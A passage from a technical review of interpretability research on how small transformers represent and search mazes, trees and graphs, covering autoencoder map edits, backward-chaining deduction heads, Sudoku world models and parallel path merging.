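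An edit made through an autoencoder is informative only if the autoencoder does not itself disturb the network. Replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction left the average token error unchanged, at 8.18 for Terry and 6.35 for Stan. Replacing them with zeros raised the error to 8.52 for Terry and 8.61 for Stan. Terry's error is a rather insensitive measure, since even zeroing the activations barely changed it, but the networks also still solved mazes as before with the reconstructions.

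The team next looked for the features that represent connections. Comparing mazes with and without a given connection worked for only some connections, partly because adding a connection can also change the path and the features that represent it. The team therefore trained decision trees, which are classifiers that apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the feature values. Each tree predicted from the features at a semicolon whether the preceding connection was a particular one, using 10,000 examples split evenly between yes and no. The features that a tree tests are candidates for representing that connection.

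In Terry, one feature was almost always enough to identify a connection. In Stan, it took two features, one specific to the connection and feature 1422, which helped to identify every connection and seems to mark semicolons in general. A second autoencoder trained on Stan showed the same arrangement.

Spies and colleagues suggest that Stan has not fully separated the map from the position vectors it adds to every token. This would also explain the earlier trouble with linear probes. A probe finds one direction that predicts a connection. In a network like Stan, that direction would mix the connection with the general semicolon feature, so pushing along it would change both. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on only one network of each kind, and Stan also has twice as many heads per layer as Terry.

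In Stan, the vectors computed from the three heads point in nearly the same directions as the autoencoder's connection features, once 0.6 times the general feature is subtracted. The team chose 0.6 because it gave the best match, but a single value for all connections is unlikely to overfit. They also replaced each head's output at a semicolon with its average over mazes that lacked the connection. This changed the connection's feature, and the heads that mattered for each part of the grid were the ones expected from their attention. In Terry, the replacement also affected the features, but the heads had no clearly separate roles.

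### Switching connections on and off

To edit the map, Spies and colleagues changed one feature in the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers on the result. They removed a connection by setting its feature to zero. To add one, they set the feature to its highest value in a small dataset. A connection that isn't in the prompt has no semicolon of its own, so they switched its feature on at every semicolon. They tried each edit on 200 examples per connection and scored it on mazes that the network had solved before the edit. An edit succeeded if the network then behaved as though the maze had changed in the same way.

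The nine-cell maze from the start shows what such an edit asks of a network. The double line is an added connection between (1,1) and (1,2):

```
(0,0)──(0,1)──(0,2)
         │      │
(1,0)──(1,1)══(1,2)
  │             │
(2,0)──(2,1)  (2,2)
```

The original path from (2,1) to (2,2) goes up through (0,1) and (0,2) and takes seven steps. With the new connection, the shortest path goes straight from (1,1) to (1,2) and takes five. The paper shows a similar case in Terry, where switching on feature 250 adds the connection (1,2) ↔ (1,3) and changes the network's path.

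Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. The evidence for this asymmetry comes only from Terry, because all of Stan's removals failed for a separate reason. In a loop-free maze, removing a connection from the path leaves no way to the target, so a removal can only produce a new path if the prompt contains an extra connection. The extra connection made the prompt longer than any that Stan could handle, so Stan failed regardless of any change to the feature.

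Even in Terry, adding a connection is a larger edit than removing one. An addition writes the feature at maximum strength at every semicolon, of which a 5×5 maze has 24. A removal effectively changes only one semicolon, because the feature is almost always zero at the others. The two cells of the removed connection also remain in the prompt, where later layers can still attend to them. The asymmetry could therefore come from the editing method as easily as from how Terry uses its map. Adding the feature at a single semicolon could test this.

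The strength of the edit also matters. When the team added connections by setting every feature to 10, the edits mostly worked less well. For the connection (4,4) ↔ (4,5), the highest activations shown in the paper are 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so 10 is unnaturally strong in Terry and a little weak in Stan.

In Stan, switching on a connection's feature at unrelated semicolons worked in a modest 35% of cases, but adding the same connection to the prompt as four more tokens would have made Stan fail. Stan's later layers can evidently use a map with more connections than Stan can read from a prompt, so at least part of its trouble with longer mazes comes from the position vectors, not from finding routes.

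### What a rerouted path implies about the target

Spies and colleagues did not isolate or edit a feature for the target. Their decision trees could not have found one, because the trees took their input from the semicolon tokens, and the causal mask stops information about the target from reaching those tokens. The team trained autoencoders on later layers of Terry while tuning the autoencoders' settings, but analysed only those trained on the residual stream after the first layer.

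Because of the mask, a change at the semicolons after the first layer also alters the map but cannot directly alter any record of the target. If the network then writes a new path to the same target, some later layer must have used the edited map. The question is whether that layer combined the map with the target to do so.

There is a good argument that the network used the target together with the edited map. In the edited nine-cell maze, the new path involves two choices. The network must leave the old path at (1,1), then turn down towards (2,2) at (1,2) instead of up to (0,2), which would take it backwards along the old path. Any added connection that shortens a path creates similar choices. The new path leaves the old one at one cell and rejoins it at another, and each of those cells has at least two ways on, unless the paths rejoin only at the target. The map alone doesn't determine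 which way is right, so a network that reliably made both choices correctly would have to use the target as well.

The network may instead just follow whatever connections are available at the current cell. tilmanr and colleagues had planned to compare their models with such a "Baseline Solver", which picks at random at forks and never goes through a wall or turns back. After an edit that changes the correct path, this solver would write the new path at most a quarter of the time, or half the time if the paths rejoin at the target. A solver that favored the added connection, perhaps because that connection's feature is now active at every semicolon, could get the first choice right every time and would have to guess only at the second. Stan's 35% falls within this range, so that figure alone cannot rule out a network that ignores the target until it gets there.

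Accuracy on unedited mazes is much stronger evidence against random choices at forks. Across the 72 pairs of start and target in the nine-cell maze, the random solver would write the correct path 46% of the time on average, and larger mazes have more forks where it could go wrong. Stan and Terry solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes, so they must be using the target at forks, at least when the map is unedited.

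A network that uses the target but looks only one step ahead on the map is harder to rule out. At each fork, it would move to the connected cell closest to the target on the grid, ignoring walls further on. With ties broken at random, this rule gets 77% of the 72 pairs right. It also reroutes correctly in the edited maze above, because at (1,1) the new connection leads to a cell one step from the target, ignoring walls, while the old path leads to a cell three steps away. The rule should do worse in larger mazes, where corridors wind more, and is unlikely to reach 94%. But a network might combine it with some lookahead, and shortcuts tend to lead towards the target, so successful reroutes would not show how much of each the network used.

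Two variations on the experiment would narrow this down without changing the internal target. One is to keep the added connection and prompt the network with (0,0) as the target. The correct path from (2,1) then goes from (1,1) up to (0,1) without using the shortcut, so a network that takes the new connection regardless of the target would make an error. The other is to add connections that create a shorter route that initially leads away from the target. A network following the closest-cell rule would then stay on the old path. Spies and colleagues grouped their results by connection, which does not separate these cases.

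Both remaining accounts give the target a role in choosing the path, but they differ on how much of the map the network uses to choose it. Neither identifies the state that carries the target. That state might be at the target token, at one of the markers after it, or at the current cell of the path, and nothing in the study distinguishes these possibilities. Influence is one of the four tests for a goal representation, and the edits establish it for the map but not for the target.

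The edits in the group's published maze papers are limited to connections, but the group intended to go further. UnSearch's proposal for 2024 listed "Goal Representation and retargeting with Maze-Transformers" as a project direction, and Ivanitskiy's page on *Understanding Search in Transformers* describes thesis work to find and re-target the search process inside transformers. Spies has since completed a doctorate at Imperial College London on interpretable representations in neural networks and now works on deceptive behaviour in frontier models, according to the FAR.AI staff page *Alex Spies*.

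### Editing a map in a task without a target

A network can respond sensibly to a changed map even without a target to combine it with. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (ICML 2026), Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku by writing out one placement at a time. It solved 97.5% of test puzzles. The aim is the same in every puzzle, so the prompt contains nothing like a target cell.

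The Sudoku network's map is organized by row, column and box rather than by cell. Linear probes for the digit in each cell levelled off at about 80% accuracy. Probes for whether a row, column or box already contains a given digit, which determines whether a move is legal, were perfect in the middle layers.

The wall probes in jirpy read the sides of cells, and the features in Stan and Terry represent connections between pairs of cells. Since connections decide which moves are legal in a maze, these networks already fit the pattern that Kniazev and Fijalkow found in Sudoku. Kniazev and Fijalkow contrast that pattern with earlier work on Othello, chess and mazes, where they say networks had one feature per cell. This isn't quite right for mazes, for which they cite Ivanitskiy and colleagues.

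To test whether the network uses this map, the researchers took 300 boards and found the digit and cell that the network was about to fill. They then changed the activations along three probe directions to make the digit appear to be already in the cell's row, column and box. The score of the planned move fell by up to 25 points from an average of 16.8, and the network's first choice changed in about 99% of cases. Around the layers with the largest effect, the new first choice was a legal move on the real board 73% to 76% of the time.

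Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same edit in the earliest layers also changed the first choice in at least 95% of cases and left a legal move about as often, even though the map only becomes readable in the middle of the network. The size of the drop is better evidence, at 24 to 25 points where the map forms and 9 to 15 points before that. The experiment still shows that directions from linear probes can sometimes be used to edit a map, which the maze group had not managed. Spies and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are generally better for this purpose, but that may be true for mazes and not for every task.

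The network found another reasonable move without having a target. One would expect any network that uses its map to respond coherently when the map is edited. In mazes, all the evidence about the target comes from the forks.

The Sudoku study also traced how the model uses its map to choose a digit in the common case where only one can go in a cell. Before the last feed-forward step, the correct digit already had the highest score for its cell in 98.8% of such cases. A set of 91 neurons then detects which cells have only one possible digit left and raises the scores of all placements in those cells by about 3 points each. When Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of the relevant neurons with its average, the correct placement's probability fell by 0.59, while other cells with only one possible digit were barely affected. An equivalent account of a maze network would have to show where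 the target enters the computation and how it determines the path chosen at a fork.

### The same kind of maze in large language models

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, asked whether general-purpose language models have maps of this kind. They tested four commercial models from 2025, all well behind the current ones, on 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9, taken from the same library. They presented each maze as either a list of connections or a grid of characters, and looked only at the models' answers.

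The maze format made a large difference. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of 5×5 mazes given as lists and 34% given as grids. For 7×7 mazes, the figures were 80% and 16%. Two of the other models also did much better with lists, but GPT-5-mini scored about 30% either way. The instructions also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved none of the 5×5 mazes given as lists when asked only for a path and 78% when told to reason first.

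Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack robust spatial world models and treat each question about a maze separately. The evidence that they treat questions separately is mixed. When the last of four questions repeated the first, Gemini usually worked through the whole search again, but Claude often referred back to its earlier answer. Failure on grids also doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks a spatial world model, since it might read the grid badly but build a good map once it has read the connections. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the models may encode the maze internally without using that encoding consistently.

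The study provides even less evidence about targets. The start and target were always at opposite corners, so a model could set off in the right direction without using the target cell given in the prompt. The most common failure was to head straight for the target, ignoring the walls. A fixed tendency to cross the grid would look the same as a response to the target, as in Rager's example of the top right corner.

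In their related-work section, Li and colleagues also wrongly credit the linearly decodable map and the adjacency heads to Niklas Nolte and colleagues, who wrote a 2024 paper on solving mazes with multi-step prediction. Both findings come from Ivanitskiy and colleagues. In an appendix, Li and colleagues also describe the maze group's approach as using an encoder-decoder model, whose encoder normally has no causal mask. The group's networks apply the mask at every position. Without it, the semicolon positions could hold information about the target, so editing them would no longer change only the map.

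## Backward search from the goal in a transformer trained on trees

The map edits in Stan and Terry did not show where the target enters the computation. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) traced that step in a network that finds paths in trees (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*). The network copies the target to the current position on the path, then searches back from the target towards the current node, one edge per layer.

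### The task

In a tree, every node has exactly one parent except the root, which has none. Nodes without children are leaves. Brinkmann and colleagues generated random trees of 16 numbered nodes with at most two children each, picked a random leaf as the target, and trained a transformer to write the path from the root to that leaf. (They call the target the goal, and use "target node" for the child end of an edge.)

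The prompt lists the 15 edges, then a vertical bar, the target, a colon and the root. Each node has two tokens, one for its role as a parent and one for its role as a child. With the comma, the bar and the colon, the vocabulary has 35 tokens. Every tree has 15 edges, so the layout is fixed. Counting from zero, the edges fill positions 0 to 43, the bar is at 44, the target at 45 and the root at 47.

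The network has six layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of width 128 and about 1.2 million parameters. It was trained on 150,000 trees and output the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in the training set. Roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ different trees are possible, so the network could not have memorised them all.

The accuracy alone shows that the network uses the target at forks, because every target is a leaf and a path that takes a wrong turn cannot reach it. In the mazes, by contrast, a network could appear to use the target just by stopping at the right cell. A rule that ignores the target reaches each leaf of a given tree with some fixed probability, and these probabilities add up to at most one. If all leaves are equally likely to be the target, the rule's average success rate is therefore at most one divided by the number of leaves. These trees have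 about five leaves on average, which puts the ceiling near 21%.

### Why search backward

The small tree below has seven nodes. The root is A and the target is G.

```
        A
       / \
      B   C
     / \   \
    D   E   F
        |
        G
```

At A, the network has to choose between B and C. A forward search would list B and C, then D, E and F, and then find G. It would also have to keep track of which nodes lie below B and which below C, and the number of nodes can double at every level. A backward search from G involves no choices, because each node has only one parent. The parent of G is E, the parent of E is B, and the parent of B is A, so the next node on the path is B. Each step requires fetching only one node, which a single attention head can do.

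### The search, layer by layer

The head in layer 1 attends from the child token of every edge to the token just before it and copies the parent from there, so that a single vector holds both ends of the edge. The head also attends from positions after the target to position 45 and copies the target.

The heads in layers 2 to 6 can then act as what Brinkmann and colleagues call *deduction heads*. At the current path position, a deduction head attends to the edge whose child is the node fetched last and copies that edge's parent, like an induction head in reverse. Ivanitskiy and colleagues had guessed that the hallway model contained something similar because one of its heads attended to the target-end marker.

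On the small tree, with the path still at A, the search runs as follows:

| Layer | What the head fetches at the current position | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the target, G | G |
| 2 | the parent of G | G, E |
| 3 | the parent of E | G, E, B |
| 4 | the parent of B | G, E, B, A |

The chain has reached the current node, and the network writes B, the node just before it in the chain. At B, the search starts again from G and finds E. The network repeats this search for every node it writes, so it needs the target at every path position.

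The later heads must also stop climbing at the right point. Brinkmann and colleagues observed that when the root is four steps from the target, the head in layer 6 does not act as a deduction head. *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, 2023), an earlier hackathon project on the same task, suggested that the feed-forward steps check whether the chain has arrived. Neither study isolated this check.

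### The target at the current position

The first evidence comes from linear probes. Brinkmann and colleagues scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect probe. A probe trained at the child token to predict the whole edge scored 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. At the parent token, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because the causal mask hides the child token, which comes next. For a probe trained at the path positions to predict the target, the score rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

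In the last result, the target can be decoded at a position where it was not already present, so the head must have moved it there. Brinkmann and colleagues multiplied the position embeddings by the head's query and key matrices and found that, from the target onward, the match is strongest with position 45, where the target sits. The head therefore finds the target by its place in the prompt. A tree with a different number of nodes would put some other token at position 45, so the network would probably fail on it, much as jirpy's route-finding got worse on prompts of an unfamiliar length.

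Sheshadri and colleagues had already tested the influence of the target in a six-layer network of the same design. They ran two prompts with the same tree but different targets, and compared the scores of the two next nodes at the fork where the correct paths separate. Patching the target's position before layer 1 changed the scores a lot, as editing the prompt would. Patching the same position after layer 1 had little effect, while patching the path position at the fork had a large one. So by the end of layer 1, the information that determines the choice at the fork has left the target token.

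This is better evidence of influence than anything from the maze networks. The deduction heads have not yet run just after layer 1, so a patch there at the path position carries over the target, not a finished answer. However, Sheshadri and colleagues looked only at the scores at one fork. To test for retargeting, one would replace the target at every path position just after layer 1 and check whether the network writes the complete path to the new leaf.

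### Swapping a head's output between trees

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the search itself with *causal scrubbing*, a 2022 method from Redwood Research. A hypothesis about a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a component represents only one fact about the input, replacing its output with its output on any other input that shares that fact should work equally well. The experimenter makes the replacement and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

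In this case, the hypothesis is that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the target. For layer 1, this is the target itself, and for layer 3 its grandparent. To test layer 3, the researchers took two trees in which the targets had the same grandparent and replaced the head's output on one tree with its output on the other. The rest of the two trees could differ. They scored the result as

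L_CS = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where L_model is the loss of the trained network, L_scrubbed its loss after the swap, and L_random the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. A score of 100% means that the swap did no harm, and 0% means that the network now does no better than uniform guessing.

For targets up to five edges away, the swaps recovered close to 100% of the performance. For more distant targets, they still preserved most of what the heads in layers 1 to 4 do. The same swap on the heads in layers 5 and 6 made the network give high probability to wrong answers, so those two heads must do something else on long paths.

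A score "close to 100%" needs to be very close to count as evidence, because the baseline, uniform guessing, is so low. With 35 tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of ln 35, or about 3.56. Suppose that after a swap the network retained the identity of the two children at a fork but lost all information about which one leads to the target. Its loss there would be ln 2, or about 0.69, and the score would still be about 81% if the intact network's loss is near zero. Steps without a fork would raise the average. One of the method's authors later commented on the Redwood post that they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret its numbers.

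The method can also pass a false hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives examples in which a swap makes the model better on some inputs and worse on others, so the average loss still recovers. This is unlikely here because the network already gets 99.7% of paths right, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The more serious limitation is that Brinkmann and colleagues swapped one head at a time. Redwood Research designed the procedure to make all the swaps a hypothesis allows at once, partly to get a single score for the whole explanation. When only one head is swapped, an unchanged part of the network might compensate for it.

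The layer 1 result is the most relevant to how the model represents the target. This head's output is interchangeable between two trees with the same target, even though almost everything else about the trees may differ. The head therefore writes the target at the path position, without any other detail that affects the answer. But because the swap keeps the target the same, it doesn't show how the path would change with a different target.

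### Longer paths and register tokens

Five deduction heads can climb at most five edges. That is not enough for this task because, if all possible trees are equally likely, about half of the targets are more than five edges from the root. In one example from the paper's appendix, the target is nine edges from the root. The path is 9, 1, 5, 13, 15, 0, 6, 12, 10, 11, and at the root, node 9, the network has to choose between nodes 1 and 7. Climbing five edges from the target, node 11, reaches only node 15.

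Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network also runs backward searches at other positions, which they call *register tokens*. These are tokens whose own content the network no longer uses, such as commas, or parent tokens that layer 1 has already copied elsewhere. Layer 1 copies a node of the tree into a register token, and the deduction heads then climb the tree from that node just as they do from the target. The last layers merge the resulting partial paths at the path position.

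In the nine-edge example, the chain at the path position after layer 4 would be 11, 10, 12, 6. A register that had started from 6 would by then hold 6, 0, 15, 13, and one that had started from 13 would hold 13, 5, 1, 9. Joining the three chains leads all the way up to the root and shows that 1 is the right child. (The starting nodes are chosen here to illustrate the merging. The paper does not list them for this tree.)

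To check that registers hold such chains, the researchers used the attention patterns to work out which nodes each register should have collected, then trained a probe to recover that piece of path after layer 4. The probe reached an F1 score of 0.93. They then replaced the registers' activations after layer 4 with those from another tree, in 10 runs of 1,000 samples, and measured the change in the scores at forks. The replacement had no effect for targets up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five edges, and a large effect beyond that. The network therefore uses the registers only at distances where its own chain is too short.

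Brinkmann and colleagues call the nodes where registers start "subgoals", but almost none of them can be waypoints picked for a particular target, because of the causal mask. The paper's examples show registers at positions 36, 39, 41, 42 and 44. With three tokens per edge, 36, 39 and 42 are parent tokens in the edge list, 41 is a comma, and 44 is the bar. All of them come before the target at position 45, so their contents are the same whichever leaf is the target. Brinkmann and colleagues also note that this computation happens before the goal is specified.

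Over 1,000 trees, most registers tended to start from one particular node number. Position 36, for example, usually started from node 6, wherever that node was in the tree. It started from another node if 6 had not yet appeared in the list, or if 6 was a leaf and so had no parent token to attend to. The layer 1 head's weights partly explain this, because each position's embedding happens to match the tokens of particular nodes.

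One possible exception is a register that the caption of the nine-edge example lists at position 45, which is the target token. The mask would allow that register to use the target, so it might hold a second copy of the chain from the target. The caption might instead be off by one, since the example in the main text has a register at 44.

Apart from that case, the registers are part of the map. They hold precomputed stretches of path, and patching them tests the map as editing connections did in the maze networks. The target is used only at the path position, where the chain that starts from it determines which stretches are relevant.

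### When the search runs out

Registers start from more or less arbitrary nodes, so sometimes none of them bridges the gap. The network then falls back on the heads in layers 5 and 6, which raise the scores of the current node's non-leaf children without using the target. If the target is more than one step away, a leaf cannot be the right next node.

On long paths, these two heads attend to the child token of every edge except those leaving the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent, and nodes already on the path also lose points. In the small tree, with the path at A, the remaining edges are B→D, B→E, C→F and E→G. If every edge counted equally, B would gain two points and C one. E would gain one and lose one, while the leaves D, F and G would each lose one. A's children, B and C, would therefore have the highest scores.

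The heuristic would also favor B if the target were F, which lies below C. It keeps the network on a legal path and away from dead ends one step ahead, but it does not identify which branch holds the target. It works better than one might expect because long paths leave few nodes for side branches. A path of 12 edges uses 13 of the 16 nodes, leaving only three, so a wrong child is often a leaf, which the heuristic avoids.

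Probes at the path position could not recover the current node's children after layer 4 (F1 of 0.00), but reached an F1 of 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. Probes for which of these children are leaves scored similarly. Brinkmann and colleagues also repeated the scrubbing experiment without altering what the last two heads read from the edges and the registers. This recovered most of the performance at all path lengths. The unaltered parts include both the registers and the heuristic, so the experiment does not separate their contributions.

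### How far the result reaches

Backward search is unusually easy in trees because each node has at most one parent, and the token format makes it easier still. A node has different tokens as parent and as child, so a head can find the edge that leads into a node without confusing it with the edges that lead out. The maze format instead has one token per cell and no direction on its connections. A loop-free maze is also a tree if the start is the root, but the list of connections does not show which neighbour of a cell is its parent. At a fork, a backward search would have to follow several neighbours or determine which one is closer to the start. Graphs where nodes have several parents raise the same difficulty.

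Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analysed it only on lists in backward order, which start with the edges at the leaves and end with those at the root. This order suits the registers because one near the end of the list is missing only edges close to the root, so its climb up the tree is rarely cut short. In a shuffled list, it could be missing any edge. According to the paper, preliminary observations suggest similar mechanisms in other orders, with different registers.

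Backward order also removes a mechanism that Sheshadri and colleagues had seen in their earlier tree network. In that network, the child token of one edge attended to the edge above it, so each edge accumulated information about its ancestors within the list. This requires the upper edge to come first, but in backward order it always comes later. The network still found the path without this mechanism. How much the mechanism contributes on ordinary shuffled lists is unknown.

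All targets were leaves, so the network never had to handle a target in the middle of the tree during training. If an experimenter patched in such a target and the network failed, they could not be sure whether the problem was the goal representation or the unfamiliar kind of target. Sheshadri and colleagues did find similar heads in a second network, trained on graphs where every node can reach every other. Its early layers also copied the target to the path positions and then attended to edges one and two steps back from the target.

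### Writing the search out

A network can also write out the backward search in its output. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that a single-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees if it writes down the intermediate steps.

Their first task is to write the path from the target up to the root, which takes one attention head. At each step, the head attends to the edge whose child is the last node written, and outputs the parent. A deduction head does the same, except that its result stays in the residual stream for the next layer instead of becoming a new item in the sequence.

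In the second task, the model writes the path up to the root and then reverses it. This takes two heads, one to move along the path and one to track the direction. On the small tree, the model writes G to E, E to B and B to A. When it reaches the root, the second head switches the direction signal, and the first head follows the written steps back down from A to B, B to E and E to G. A path of m edges takes 2m steps.

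Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, starting from weights of zero, reaches these solutions. The number of training steps needed to bring the loss below ε grows roughly as 1/ε for the first task and as 1/ε^(3/2) for the second. The training trees are perfect binary trees of a fixed depth, but the result extends to any tree whose nodes come from the same set of labels. In experiments, the loss also went to zero on 1,024 test trees of various depths whose nodes had up to three children.

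The proof covers a much simplified transformer. It has no feed-forward step, and training adjusts only the matrices that determine attention. Each edge arrives as one vector that already contains both its nodes, so the model doesn't have to combine them as layer 1 of Brinkmann's network does. The training data also include the backward path, so the model learns a search that its examples show explicitly. The theorem doesn't explain why Brinkmann's network learned to search backward from examples that contained only paths from the root to the target.

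The two methods also differ in how far they can search. In a single forward pass, the number of layers limits how far the model can climb up the tree from the goal, so longer paths also require registers and the leaf heuristic. When the model writes out its steps, one layer is enough for a path of any length, because each step only requires finding one parent.

Brinkmann's network retrieves the target again for every node of the path. In the written search, the one-layer model needs the target only for the first step. After that, it needs only the last node it wrote to continue up the tree. If an experimenter replaced that node with one from another branch, the search would continue up that branch, even though the prompt still named the original target.

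## Parallel reachability search in general graphs

A node in a tree has one parent, so the network Brinkmann and colleagues studied could follow a single chain back from the target. In most graphs a node can have several parents, and a backward search must track them all. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on such graphs and concluded that the models search from every node at once. If that is right, most of the computation could be the same whatever the target is.

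### Predicting one step

The graphs are directed and acyclic, which means that every edge points one way and no route returns to where it began. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then gives the start, the target (the "goal" in the paper) and the start again as the current node. The network outputs only the next node on a path to the target. In the paper's example the start is 8, the target is 6, and the correct output is 3:

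```
2 ──→ 3 ──→ 6
      ↑
      8 ──→ 4 ──→ 1
```

The main network has six layers with one attention head each. Unlike the maze and tree networks, it has no causal mask, because the researchers wanted tokens in a randomly ordered list to attend to one another freely. Information about the target can therefore reach the edge tokens from the first layer on. Only an experiment could show whether the vectors at those tokens depend on the target.

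Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty of an example by its lookahead,

L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|),

where P is the path from the start to the target and the Sᵢ are paths from the start that otherwise share no node with P. Both branches from node 8 have two steps, so the lookahead is 2. The second term is there because a network can also choose by elimination, once every other branch has ended without meeting the target. By this definition the fork at (0,1) in the nine-cell maze has a lookahead of three, one less than the distance to the target, because the longest wrong branch ends after three steps.

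Ordinary random graphs rarely require much lookahead. In the "naïve" training set, where each node gets one to four parents chosen at random from the nodes before it, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2 and almost never above 6. The researchers therefore built a "balanced" set in which every lookahead is equally common. They first connect the start to the target with a chain of L edges, then attach other chains of length L or L + 1 to the start. These chains alone would leave shortcuts, because the start would be the only node without a parent and every other node would have exactly one. So they also add extra nodes with varying numbers of parents and children, and a chain that leads into the start. A third set contains only stars, in which several equally long chains leave the start and one of them ends at the target.

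They trained on 883 million examples from each set, with at most 41 nodes per graph:

| Training set | Naïve graphs | Stars | Balanced, lookahead 1–4 | Balanced, 5–13 | Balanced, 14–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve | 99% | 81% | 93–100% | 26–43% | 49–52% |
| Stars | 65% | 100% | 98–100% | 96–100% | 92–100% |
| Balanced | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96–100% | 97–99% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 99–100% | 49–96% |

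The naïve-trained network looks excellent on its own kind of graph and fails as soon as it has to search five steps ahead. Its accuracy seems to recover at long lookaheads only because guessing gets easier. From a lookahead of 14, just two branches fit into 41 nodes, so a guess is right half the time. Training on stars carries over well to balanced graphs but poorly to naïve ones, perhaps because no node in a star has more than one parent. (Standard next-token training on whole paths fails on star graphs, for reasons that come up later.)

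### Merging paths

Saparov and colleagues propose that the network uses *exponential path merging*. Each node's vector holds a set of nodes that it can reach or a set of nodes that can reach it. In each layer, a node attends to another node at the edge of its own set and adds that node's set to its own. Because both sets have grown in earlier layers, each merge can double the distance a set spans.

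Take a chain v0 → v1 → … → v9 with v0 as the start and v9 as the target, which has a lookahead of nine if another branch is at least as long. If every node collects the nodes behind it, the set at v9 can grow like this:

| Layer | v9 copies from | Set at v9 afterwards | Reached by single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v8 | v8 to v9 | v8 |
| 2 | v8 | v7 to v9 | v7 |
| 3 | v7 | v5 to v9 | v6 |
| 4 | v5 | v1 to v9 | v5 |

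After four merges, the set at v9 includes v1, the correct next node. A search that moves one step per layer, like the backward chaining in trees, needs eight layers to reach v1 and nine to reach the start.

The search's speed depends on the other nodes accumulating nodes in parallel. In layer 4, v9 gains four nodes from v5 in a single copy, which is possible only because v5 accumulated them over the first three layers. If the search ran from the target alone, v5 would hold only itself.

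### Reconstructing the computation

To test the proposal, the researchers reconstructed the computation for individual examples:

1. In the last layer, they set each attention weight from the final token to zero, and separately raised it to the largest weight in its row. If either change lowered the score of the network's answer by more than a threshold, they marked the weight as important. (Raising weights matters because some heads attend to every token except one, and the exception carries the information.)
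2. They repeated this in earlier layers and kept the weights that affected the answer or the important weights in the last layer.
3. To find out what each important weight depended on, they replaced a node number in the prompt with an unused one, or blanked a position, and checked whether the match between the two tokens changed. They held the earlier attention fixed meanwhile.
4. Working up from the first layer, they kept only operations whose inputs earlier operations could have supplied, and then only those with a route to the output.

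An example counts as explained if, for every node on the path from the start to the target, an unbroken series of merges carries that node's information to the final token. In the balanced-trained network, 92% to 99% of examples were explained, measured in groups of 100 at lookaheads from 1 to 19 and on naïve graphs. The figure never exceeded 5% in an untrained network, so the procedure doesn't find such merges in every network.

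However, the procedure can explain examples that the network gets wrong. It explained 88% of the naïve-trained network's examples with a lookahead of five, though that network answers only 26% correctly at that distance. Merging along the correct path is evidently not enough to produce a correct answer, and something else must go wrong in this network, possibly when it compares the branches. The high percentages for the balanced-trained network therefore support the claim that it merges paths, but they do not show that the merges account for its accuracy. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms or heuristics may operate alongside path merging.

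The merges are also less efficient than in the chain above. In the balanced-trained network, only 69% to 86% of them joined the largest sets available at that layer. Six layers are more than enough for a lookahead of 20, so training does not require the network to double its range at every layer. This may be why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 can still handle lookaheads of 13 and 14 before its accuracy declines to chance.

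### Larger graphs

Training became unreliable as the graphs grew. Among eight-layer networks trained with 14 random seeds per graph size, the share that learned the balanced set within 236 million examples fell to nearly zero as the graphs approached 50 nodes. Eight layers are enough for a solution at this size, so depth does not explain the failures. The largest lookahead that fits into 50 nodes is 24, which six ideal merges can cover.

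Making the networks bigger did not help. Saparov and colleagues compared networks with 0.9 to 60.4 million parameters on graphs of up to 31 nodes. The larger ones reached an early plateau sooner, but size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to get past it. Decoder-only networks, which have a causal mask, had similar trouble. Networks that could write out intermediate steps also struggled, although three layers were then enough for depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up. In a variant that split each step in two, networks were good at choosing a visited node with unexplored children but poor at naming one of those children.

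The paper concludes that scale will not produce robust search under standard training, but concedes that much larger models might behave differently. Results at sixty million parameters are limited support for such a general claim. Performance also depends on the kind of graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others (2025)* reports that accuracy approaches 100% as grid graphs grow, because larger grids supply more training pairs, but that graphs made of disconnected chains remained hard.

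Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, give one reason why the training data matter so much. They study a simplified transformer that predicts which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph are connected, and prove that with L layers it can handle distances up to 3^L and no further. Training graphs with connected pairs beyond that distance encourage the model to use a shortcut, calling two nodes connected if both have many neighbours. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on similar graphs but almost always wrong on two separate ten-node chains. It handled the chains when the researchers removed graphs with distances above nine from the training data. This result fits the failure of naïve training only loosely, because the naïve training data lacked long searches. It also does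 not explain the failures at 50 nodes, where the network had more layers than it needed.

### Which way the search runs

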